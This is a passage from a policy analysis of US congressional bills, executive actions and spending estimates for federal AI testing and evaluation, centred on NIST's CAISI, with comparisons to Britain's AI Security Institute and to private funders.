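- work by the defence, energy and homeland security departments on assessing whether AI adds to chemical, biological and nuclear threats;
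- research on trustworthy AI, including transparency, explanation and security.

The senators also wanted agencies to test AI systems properly before buying them, and asked the Commerce Department to help companies get artificial data sets for testing. They did not give a dollar amount for any of these items.

Advocacy groups such as the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, objected that the senators were much more specific about spending than about rules. The criticism was fair because the senators left most regulation to the committees, but a plan that tried to settle both spending and regulation might have lost the Republican senators' support.

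The budget was the more serious obstacle. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, noted that the government spent about $3 billion on non-defence AI research in FY2023, of which only about $1.8 billion had AI as its core subject. Under the caps, large increases were very unlikely without special measures. Schumer said that defence would need about as much as the proposed non-defence spending, for a total of some $64 billion a year. He also acknowledged that the senators had not yet worked out how to get the money.

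Emergency funding was a sensible way to get around the spending caps, and the 2022 semiconductor funding gave Schumer a precedent. But the plan also needed the agreement of the House and the president, and Congress never passed the emergency bill. The closest it came was the July 2025 budget law, which provided $265 million for AI at the Energy Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, less than 1% of the $32 billion target.

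The commission's schedule called for $16 billion in FY2025. Actual spending was about $3.3 billion, a fifth of that, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* describes spending as levelling out at about that figure over four years. If FY2026 was similar, the government spent about a tenth of the $32 billion target.

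CSIS accepts that the target may no longer be feasible but still wants more public money. It argues that companies, which put more than $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, invest too little in work that benefits everyone, such as interpretability and security. This argument supports funding particular subjects more than it supports any overall spending target. In FY2025, NIST's AI appropriation was about 1.5% of the government's spending on non-defence AI research. If that spending had reached $32 billion and NIST had kept its share, its AI budget would have been nearly $500 million. But Congress could also have doubled NIST's AI budget by moving $51 million to it from within the existing total.

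### The CREATE AI Act

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills. Seven would give NIST new work, from guidelines on preparing federal data to a national database of AI flaws. One concerns the future of CAISI. The CREATE AI Act and the Workforce for AI Trust Act deal more directly with research capacity.

The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The 2020 act had set up a task force of 12 people from government, universities and private organisations to plan such a resource. In its final report in January 2023, the task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The Senate roadmap endorsed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but that version expired with the last Congress.

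The present bill would let researchers, teachers, students and small businesses use the resource. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0, after adopting Obernolte's revised text and an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, that would make the resource's parts work together.

The House Science Committee's summary of the bill gives no dollar amount. For FY2026, the Senate appropriators' report set aside $30 million for the pilot, and the House report set aside $25 million. The task force estimated that the resource would need an average of $433 million a year. The Senate amount would cover about 7% of that, not counting company donations.

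A permanent resource would still have some value at that size. NSF runs the pilot under its general powers and could end it whenever its priorities changed. Enacting the bill would make the resource harder to close, so researchers could plan a three-year study with more confidence that the computers would still be available. But the bill wouldn't require appropriators to pay for new computers.

### The Workforce for AI Trust Act

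The Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) would have NSF support fellowships, practical training and workshops that bring different disciplines together to build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI. NIST would write a national framework listing the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI jobs require. Employers could use it to describe the job of an AI evaluator, which now varies a good deal between organisations.

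Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, offered the revised text, and the committee approved the bill by 35 votes to 0. Members also adopted two amendments by voice vote. One, from Emilia Sykes of Ohio, adds AI's effects on jobs and the economy as a research subject. The other, from Foushee, supports independent testing and evaluation of AI. Because the bill is about training, this support probably means preparing more people to test systems they didn't build, rather than funding the tests.

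The bill addresses a real shortage. NIST wants 34 more people for its AI work, and universities are admitting fewer doctoral students. Fellowships could help, particularly those for statisticians and psychologists who know how to design a test but have never worked on AI. The committee's summary doesn't give a dollar amount for this bill either. If NSF had to pay for the fellowships out of a shrinking budget, it might take the money from research grants that already support students.

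Committee approval allows the House to vote on a bill but doesn't require it to. Either bill would also have to pass the Senate before this Congress ends in early January. The unanimous votes suggest that the sponsors could find support again in the next Congress. They are weaker evidence that Congress would fund the programmes, since members can agree much more easily that a programme should exist than on which other programme to cut to fund it.

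### Prize competitions

In their 2024 roadmap, the four senators also asked for money for "AI Grand Challenge" programmes, modelled on prizes that DARPA and the private XPRIZE foundation had run. They pointed to two bills. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had introduced the AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236), and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, had introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which had a section on prizes. The four senators wanted the programmes to address uses of AI that would transform science, engineering or medicine, and basic problems in designing secure and efficient software and hardware. They gave no total for the prizes. Both bills expired in January 2025, and senators introduced a new Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026.

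The 2020 act already directs NSF to run prize competitions where appropriate, so a prize bill would mainly add a list of subjects and, if appropriators agreed, some money. Better testing could be one of those subjects. For example, NSF might offer $5 million to the first team that predicts an AI agent's failure rate in a hospital or bank to within two percentage points, using only tests from before the agent went into service. If no team succeeded, the government would keep most of the money.

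A prize of this kind would suit companies and well-funded laboratories better than most university groups. The winner receives the money only at the end, but a professor has to pay students every month, so many people who work on evaluation would still need a grant before they could compete.

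## Bills to give federal AI testing a legal basis and a budget

The laws of 2020 and 2022 gave NIST duties on AI but did not create CAISI. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would give the centre a legal basis. In 2025 and 2026, some members also proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models, which would need funding.

### What the centre lacks without a law

A Commerce Secretary created CAISI without legislation, so a later Secretary can close it without asking Congress. Howard Lutnick changed its name and much of its mission this way in June 2025. If a law required the department to have such a centre, a Secretary would have to persuade Congress to repeal that law before closing the centre.

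A basis in law gives a testing office only limited protection. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office by law, and Defense Secretary Hegseth still cut its staff by half. A Secretary could also leave the director's post empty or fill it with someone with no interest in testing. The two House proposals that provide for a director give the post no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

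Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would have NIST establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. Under that wording, NIST could reasonably decline to set up the centre if Congress provided no money.

CAISI also has no statutory duties. Its current duties come from Lutnick's announcement and the Action Plan, and the 2020 act only permits NIST to support research on AI measurement. A legal duty to evaluate AI systems would help staff resist an official who wanted them to stop, and would give congressional committees a standard to check the centre's work against.

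Hiring is another weakness. NIST can appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules on pay and recruitment, but that limit covers the whole agency and the power is temporary. The House proposals would let the centre pay such experts up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. Paying 15 people that maximum instead of $169,279, the higher of the two salaries NIST has planned for most of its new AI posts, would cost about $1.8 million more a year, plus benefits.

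The centre also has no authorized funding amount of its own. An authorized amount would give its supporters a figure to cite when appropriators provide less, but it would not guarantee full funding. NIST's AI work as a whole gets only about half of what the 2020 act authorized.

### The bills that lapsed in 2024

In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. On 11 September, the House Science Committee approved its own bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which would have created a centre to keep the country ahead in research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Neither bill got a vote in the full House or Senate before that Congress ended in January 2025.

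The bills probably failed more because of their timing than because of opposition from the big AI companies. Both left committee late in an election year, when Donald Trump was campaigning on a promise to repeal President Biden's order on AI. After he won, Republicans had little reason to make Biden's institute permanent before the new administration had decided what to do with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all endorsed the House bill, and they had little to lose from a centre with no power to regulate.

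The House bill's successor, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, has a less specific purpose. It is meant to ensure American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation of artificial intelligence systems". It still lists robustness and reliability among the subjects for technical standards, but its statement of purpose no longer mentions "safety". This is consistent with the administration's renaming of the centre, and may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

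### Three proposals from 2026

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the new Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) in February with one other Republican and two Democrats. Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 in June with committee chairman Brian Babin, two other Republicans and Valerie Foushee. Earlier that month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The table shows H.R. 9363 before the committee amended it.

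| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | June discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Voluntary guidelines and test methods; testbeds shared with the Energy Department | Evaluations of American and foreign systems; measurement research; support for standards | 27 duties, including licensing private auditors |
| Money for the centre | No sum | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | $100 million a year, FY2027 to FY2029, plus fees |
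| Limit on specially paid experts | 30 across NIST | 15 at the centre | None |
| Expiry | None for the centre; seven years for the testbeds | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Status | Introduced 26 February | Approved by committee 25 June | Not formally introduced |

The Senate bill would give the centre a permanent legal basis but no budget, while the House proposals would fund it only until a set date. If the centre needed a new law every three or five years, it would have a reason to avoid offending Congress, although its staff might keep working under NIST's general powers if the law expired.

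S. 3952, a U.S. Senate bill, relies on cooperation and gives the centre no new enforcement powers. NIST would have to set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups within 180 days and consult it at least quarterly. Companies could volunteer their models for testing, including the models inside AI agents and robots.

Its most useful provision for evaluation science is probably the testbed programme, which NIST and the Energy Department would run together. They would have to develop automated tests that others can repeat, measure how much computing each test needs, and look for ways to reduce it. Where practicable, they would produce versions for high, medium and low computing budgets, so a university team that could not afford the full test might still run a smaller one. The programme would also give priority to security risks, such as AI systems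 that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories.

NIST would normally have to reimburse the laboratories. If one classified evaluation took four laboratory scientists three months, at a full cost of $500,000 per scientist per year, it would cost $500,000, and ten would use nearly half of CAISI's present $11 million budget. The bill allows a waiver but bars the Commerce Department from using the Energy Department's money, so NIST would get free help only if the laboratories were willing to absorb the cost.

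The testbed programme has two other weaknesses. Only NIST and the company concerned could see a company's confidential material. Read literally, that rule would exclude the Energy Department scientists helping to run the tests. The two departments would also judge the programme by how well it encouraged partnerships and the use of AI, and it could do both even if its tests failed to predict how models perform in practice.

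H.R. 9363 is shorter and defines the centre's job more clearly. The substitute text that Obernolte took to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), requires evaluations of systems from the United States and from "foreign adversaries", and a programme of measurement research to "benchmark the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems over time. This would make part of what the 2020 act permits mandatory.

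The centre could test unreleased American models only under voluntary agreements, as it does now. Information from a company would be exempt from public disclosure, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These terms should make companies more willing to share information, but an agency with the power to act on a serious fault might have to prove the fault again from other evidence.

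The bill would allow but not require the director to publish evaluations, so it would not have prevented the pause in public reports that the White House reportedly ordered in June. It would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which could help if the Commerce Department were reluctant to pass on bad news. The Commerce Secretary would also have to report the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps to Congress each year.

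The bill authorizes $20 million a year for CAISI, less than the $28 million the president requested for FY2027. Appropriators could still provide the larger amount, because the House often waives its rule against spending more than the law authorizes, but supporters of a bill to strengthen the centre would not normally want a ceiling below the president's request. The authorization would also stay at $20 million for six years. With 3% inflation, that amount would buy in FY2032 what about $17 million buys in FY2027.

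The June draft would make the centre more like a regulator. It reuses text from S. 3952, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, including provisions for tasks far removed from testing, such as keeping a list of occupations that need more training. The centre would also license private auditors, review their findings and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. The draft would remove the limit on specially paid experts for all of NIST as well as for the centre.

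The $100 million would have to cover auditor oversight and the new transparency rules as well as the centre's other work. The centre could also charge fees to the auditors and to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up to the full cost of its duties, and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. Fee income would let it expand under a stopgap funding bill, when NIST usually can't start new projects. But appropriators short of money might treat the fees as a reason to provide less.

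If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or 4% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. But the draft leaves the formula to the centre, which could charge larger companies more. The companies could also fairly object to paying for tasks such as the list of occupations.

### The markup of 25 June 2026

The House Science Committee marked up H.R. 9363 on the same day as nine other AI bills. At a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full House. Members first adopted Obernolte's substitute by voice vote, which kept the $20 million a year, and then added three subjects for the centre to cover, also by voice vote.

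Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added the development of standards for AI agents. Foushee added research on explaining AI systems and interpreting their internal workings. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, had the centre assess trends in AI systems that do AI research and development by themselves, according to the House Science Committee.

Companies' automation of their own research, the subject Whitesides added, may be the hardest to study. The best evidence is in their internal records of how much of an experiment AI agents designed and how often a person had to correct them. The centre could ask for those records under a voluntary agreement but could not demand them. Without them, it would have to infer the trend from public benchmarks, which measure related skills under artificial conditions.

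Obernolte then offered an amendment to raise the authorization in his own bill to $100 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he called the lower figure "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 specially paid experts. Zoe Lofgren withdrew a third amendment on appropriations.

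Babin said he supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors to "get that number right going forward". The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0.

Babin's political argument was reasonable, because the House usually passes uncontroversial bills under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and a fivefold increase in funding could have lost the bill some Republican votes. Obernolte's $100 million figure also came from his June draft, where it paid for the oversight of auditors as well, and H.R. 9363 does not include that oversight.

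The committee's reason for leaving the figure at $20 million is less clear. Members could have copied the president's $28 million, which Republicans would have struggled to call excessive. NIST expects the extra $16 million in its own request to fund 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. At the same rate, the $9 million difference between CAISI's present budget and the authorized sum would fund about 14, who would have the three new subjects to cover.

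A centre of CAISI's size would have trouble spending $100 million well in its first year, because good evaluators are scarce. That is a better argument against appropriating the full amount at once than against authorizing it, since Congress could appropriate $30 million in the first year and more as the centre grew.

### Do duties grow faster than money?

The markup gives some support to the complaint that Congress assigns work faster than it pays for it. Apart from H.R. 9363, the committee approved six bills that day with new tasks for NIST:

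- guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI models;
- a pilot programme on documenting AI models;
- research and standards for detecting AI-generated content;
- a voluntary programme and national database for reporting AI flaws;
- a national framework of the skills that AI jobs require;
- better ways to measure data centres' use of energy and water.

The committee's summaries do not give a cost for any of the six. NIST's budget request implies about $204,000 a year in pay and benefits for each full-time equivalent, so if each of the six needed five people, the total would be $6.1 million a year. That is about 13% of the $46 million NIST has for AI outside CAISI. NIST might fund the work on energy and water from another part of its budget, but then it would have to cut something there.

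Members of Congress have continued to propose duties for CAISI since June. Whitesides is co-leading a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have CAISI track how AI systems develop their successors. His office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

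Other evidence counts against the complaint. Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have required the centre to assess risks to children. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, told the committee that the majority had threatened to drop the data-centre bill if she offered an amendment about effects on nearby communities. The committee was therefore limiting new duties as well as new money, though it limited duties less consistently. Some of the tasks it approved resemble work NIST already does, so not all of them would need new staff.

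The committee could decide how much money H.R. 9363 would authorize, but it could not provide the money. Members added duties to the bill without raising an amount that its sponsor considered too low, so the complaint is fair about that bill. Whether it is fair about Congress as a whole depends on the FY2027 appropriations, which are not finished.

AIP's page tracking the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the June vote. Babin will have little time to keep his promise, because the bill expires with this Congress in early January, when Democrats take control of the House and he loses the chairmanship. His support for a higher figure could still help a new version, which would probably need Republican votes in the Senate.

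### The June executive order

Without waiting for Congress to expand testing, President Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models in his June order on advanced AI, according to a Roll Call story republished by ArcaMax.

An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the other agencies involved have to use their existing staff and budgets. This spreads the cost across several agencies and makes it hard to see. One practical advantage is that the National Security Agency has experts with clearances and doesn't depend on CAISI's $11 million. But each review takes people away from other work, and a later president could end the arrangement as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

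The approach has since become less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the administration's current practice as effectively approval before release. They also report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The developers would presumably pay these auditors, which would shift part of the cost of testing from taxpayers to companies without Congress voting on it. Because no law backs the deadline, it is unclear what the government could do to a company that missed it.

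### Who would carry out compulsory tests

Under one proposed framework, developers would need an assessment before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make the Energy Department responsible for testing advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part in its evaluation programme before releasing such a system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Taxpayers would presumably pay for most of the work. The department could draw on the scientists and classified knowledge of its national laboratories, which would suit tests for nuclear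 risks better than tests of whether a model gives reliable answers to ordinary users.

The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private auditors, requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. Obernolte and Trahan developed it from their June draft and introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight* (2026). The draft defined large developers by revenue, but the bill bases its higher tiers on AI development spending over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This change is sensible because a new company can spend billions on a dangerous model before it earns much.

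Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still relies on independent organisations for the testing, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. These organisations would need the government to decide which tests to run and what counts as a failure. Otherwise, two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations but adds a licence, so a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and reading the audits and deciding on each model occupies ten officials for a month. The office would need about 17 reviewers, at a cost of roughly $3.5 million a year in pay and benefits. Congress could easily afford that, but 17 people might struggle if several companies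 released models in the same week.

The SAFE AI Act would require a much larger government staff. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

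If the government assigned 20 evaluators to each of five companies, their pay and benefits would cost about $20 million a year at NIST's rates. That equals the whole authorization in H.R. 9363, leaving nothing for computing time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The delay is a drawback, but the government would need much of that time to hire and train the evaluators.

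Testers who work inside a company would see things that outside auditors miss, such as how a model behaves before its developer adds safeguards. But they might come to share the company's view of the risks, or hope to work there later. Bank supervisors have long had the same problem with examiners stationed at large banks, and rotating the examiners reduces it.

### Who would pay

Hashim and colleagues give no staffing or funding figures for the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals. Congress could appropriate money for testing, a public tester could charge fees, or companies could pay private auditors.

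With appropriations, taxpayers pay to check private companies' commercial products, and a late budget could delay the tests. Under the June draft, the companies would instead pay the centre, which would set the fees by a public rule. There are precedents in banking and medicine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds its examiners through charges on banks, and manufacturers pay fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products. An agency funded by fees may become too anxious to please the companies that pay them, although a company can't switch regulators as it can switch auditors.

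Anthropic's confidential draft bill would have private evaluators register with the Commerce Department and would let developers pay them as long as the payment is not "contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation.

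That rule prevents the most blatant conflict of interest, where an auditor earns more for a favourable report, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient auditor next time. If an audit costs $2 million and the developer needs four a year, a strict auditor risks losing $8 million a year. Congress could reduce this pressure by having companies pay into a common fund and letting the government assign the auditors.

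Anthropic described its draft as a set of sensible policies it had advocated since June. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A high threshold would also reduce the value of paying for good tests, because the government could do little with a finding that fell just below it.

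The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The argument is strong while the number stays small, because five companies can't support many competing auditors. Private auditors would have more of an advantage if dozens of companies needed testing.

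All these plans depend on the same small pool of people. If the law required private audits, auditing firms would compete for CAISI's staff, offering salaries that developers ultimately paid for. The centre might then lose its best evaluators just as it became responsible for checking the firms' work. Raising the limit on the number of specially paid experts would therefore matter more under a private system than the few posts involved suggest.

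Compulsory audits could also leave evaluation science short of money. Developers have reason to buy the cheapest test that satisfies the law, but little reason to fund research on whether that test is any good. The June draft partly addresses this problem by letting the centre use fees for all its functions, including checks on existing test methods. Congress could go further and reserve a share of the fees for research. A tenth of $100 million in annual fees would be $10 million, almost as much as CAISI's present budget.

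### The defence bill

In December 2026, supporters of CAISI had one more possible route, which was to add a section to the FY2027 defence authorization bill. Congress passed the 2020 AI act as part of that year's defence authorization. The FY2027 text dated 8 December from the U.S. House of Representatives already has divisions on the State Department, water projects and forests, so a section on a Commerce Department laboratory would not be out of place.

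The bill's procurement and research titles contain no section devoted to CAISI. This is weak evidence that the rest of the bill also lacks one, because those titles cover weapons and the Defense Department's own programmes. Negotiators would be more likely to put a provision on the centre in the last division, "Other Matters".

The June discussion draft would be harder to attach in full because it would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that this could conflict with bills California lawmakers introduced in December. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but opposed the block on state laws. H.R. 9363 has no such provision and passed its committee unanimously, so negotiators could accept it more easily.

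## How much is spent in all, and whether it is enough

The federal government probably spends between $90 million and $385 million a year on AI reliability and evaluation research. The range is wide because agencies don't report the figure, so anyone estimating it has to guess how much of a larger AI budget goes to this work.

### Why there is no official total

Agencies usually record research spending by office and broad subject, but evaluation is spread across many offices and subjects. A project to help self-driving cars recognise unfamiliar roads could count as robotics, machine learning or transport research. When CAISI tests a model, much of the cost is staff time, which doesn't appear in any list of grants.

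*Spurring Science*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, draws on 235,692 competitive grants from 45 agencies. It warns that agencies report grant data very differently, which limits any analysis however researchers collect the data. A grant database would also miss most of DARPA's programmes because they run on contracts.

### The government's count of AI research

The closest thing to an official figure comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal computing research. Agencies sort their computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI, and estimate how much of their work in the other 11 also advances AI.

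NITRD calls these two amounts "core AI" and "AI crosscut". Each project is classified by its main purpose. General research on machine vision counts as core AI, but research on robots counts as robotics, even if the robots use machine learning. Security research has its own category, except for work on problems unique to AI, such as an attacker exploiting flaws in a system's goals.

The latest count is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Amounts are in millions of dollars.

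| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI research in other categories | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| **Total** | **3,911** | **4,191** | **2,823** |

The FY2025 total is about 2% of all federal research and development funding that year, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $192.2 billion. The one-third drop in FY2026 is only what the president requested. The council used his figures even though it published the count in May 2026, months after Congress had rejected many of his proposed cuts.

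The new total is also larger than the $3.3 billion usually cited for FY2025, mainly because it includes the Defense Department. Without that department and DARPA, the new total is $3.34 billion. NITRD described its older figures as non-defense spending, although it listed several Defense Department offices among the contributors.

Some of the figures are less precise than they appear. The National Institutes of Health accounts for 30% of the FY2025 total, and most of its share comes from categories other than AI. It attributes 40.3% of its research on large data sets to AI in each of the three years, which suggests that it applies a fixed percentage instead of examining the projects each year.

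Agencies' own totals can differ from NITRD's. For FY2024, NSF reported $636 million of AI research in its budget documents, while NITRD's tables list $825 million for NSF. The $189 million difference is more than three times NIST's entire AI appropriation.

The count leaves out IARPA, which takes part in the NITRD programme but has no line in the spending tables. The AI category covers benchmarks, evaluation methods, testbeds and dependable systems as well as research to make AI more capable, and agencies report a single sum for all of it.

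### Which projects to count

The most useful study of the federal share is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which looked at grants from NSF's computing directorate between FY2018 and FY2022. A search for AI-related keywords found about 1,000 grants a year. The researchers read the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly chosen grants from each year, discarded those that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by purpose.

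An estimated 10% to 15% of the AI money went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. The overall share showed no clear trend, even though NSF and the White House were talking more about trustworthy AI. Programmes devoted to the subject accounted for only about $20 million of nearly $800 million a year.

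Including projects for which trustworthiness was a secondary aim raised the share to about 18%. Suppose NSF awards $1.2 million over three years for a model that finds tumours more accurately and also shows doctors what it based its answer on. Because the main purpose is better performance, a strict count would exclude the project, while a broad count would add $400,000 a year to the trustworthy AI total. If a quarter of the work concerned the explanations, $100,000 a year would be fairer, but an abstract would rarely include that detail. A count of reliability research alone might exclude the project entirely, because a model can explain its answer clearly and still be wrong.

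The yearly percentages are also uncertain because the samples were small. If 60 of one year's 100 grants were about AI and seven of those were mainly about trust, the 95% Wilson interval for trust's share of the AI grants would run from 6% to 22%. Combining the five years narrows the interval considerably. The Federation warned that its results depended heavily on individual judgment.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published on the forum LessWrong, adds up AI safety funding by source. It puts the 2024 total at $111.2 million, including $10 million from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. That would make the federal share 9%, but the list includes no other federal programme. The total may also count some of Open Philanthropy's money twice, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for NSF's programme.

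### A rough estimate

The estimate below assumes that a certain share of each agency's AI spending goes to reliability and evaluation. Amounts are in millions of dollars. NSF's figures are for FY2024 and the rest are for FY2025.

| | Low assumption | Low | High assumption | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Half of its AI appropriation | 26 | All of it | 51 |
| NSF | 6% of the computing directorate's AI spending | 21 | 18% of AI spending across NSF | 114 |
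| Defense Department | 6% of DARPA's core AI spending | 19 | 18% of the whole department's, including DARPA's | 136 |
| Energy Department | 1% of core AI spending | 5 | 6% | 29 |
| FDA and ARPA-H | Half of the FDA's core AI spending | 19 | All of it, plus a tenth of ARPA-H's AI spending | 54 |
| **Total** | | **90** | | **384** |

The 6% and 18% come from the Federation's study, where 6% is the share for robustness and safety alone and 18% is the share for anything at least partly about trustworthy AI. Applying them to the Defense Department is a guess, because DARPA doesn't choose projects the way NSF does. The department's core AI spending for FY2025 included $100 million of supplemental money. The assumed percentages are lower for the Energy Department, because most of its AI money is for scientific discovery, and higher for the FDA, because its researchers mainly study how to judge medical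 devices.

The high total includes some research on privacy and fairness that has little to do with reliability. But both totals leave out IARPA, the National Institutes of Health, and the transport and veterans' departments, so the true figure could be higher if those agencies do a lot of this work. Both totals also leave out shared computing, such as the National AI Research Resource. Congress provided $30 million for it in FY2026, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, but researchers use it for every kind of AI project.

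To avoid double counting, the estimate does not add programmes to agency figures that already include them. NIST's figure includes CAISI, for example, and DARPA's includes AI Quantified. Five agencies contributed $118.5 million to the national AI institutes in FY2023, including $4.7 million from NIST, so adding the institutes' full budgets to NIST's AI spending would count that $4.7 million twice.

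The Defense Department accounts for 40% of the gap between the two totals. The gap would shrink considerably if DARPA published what it spends on each of its AI assurance programmes. Even the high total is about 9% of the federal AI research spending that NITRD counts.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's 2025 spending review gave its AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If that covers four years, as Britain's latest research settlement does, it averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million. This is consistent with the Associated Press estimate that CAISI gets about an eighth as much as the British institute.

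The gap will probably widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), or nearly 15 times CAISI's annual budget, though Britain may spend it over several years.

The institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models by July 2026, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). In FY2025, NIST had 67 full-time equivalents for all its AI work, including CAISI.

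However, CAISI is only one part of the American effort, while the British institute does much of its government's work on advanced AI. The low estimate of spending by the whole United States government slightly exceeds the institute's average budget. The institute also has a narrower subject than the American total, because its remit does not include work such as checking whether a hospital's X-ray software still works. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

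### Philanthropists and companies

Philanthropists now spend much more on AI safety than the government spends on CAISI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists funders that gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals include some money twice, because funders give to each other, and they also cover training courses, policy work and new organisations. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 figure, but that money covers catastrophic risks in general.

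Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. It doesn't say how much of this was for evaluation. One of its grants gives Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, more than $70 million over two years. That is more than $35 million a year, about three times CAISI's annual budget.

The leading AI companies don't publish a comparable figure for testing. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If it kept spending at that rate and put 1% toward testing, the testing would cost about $195 million a year. But developers test a model constantly while they build it, so a company could reasonably count either a small or a very large part of its research budget as testing.

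### Arguments for more public money

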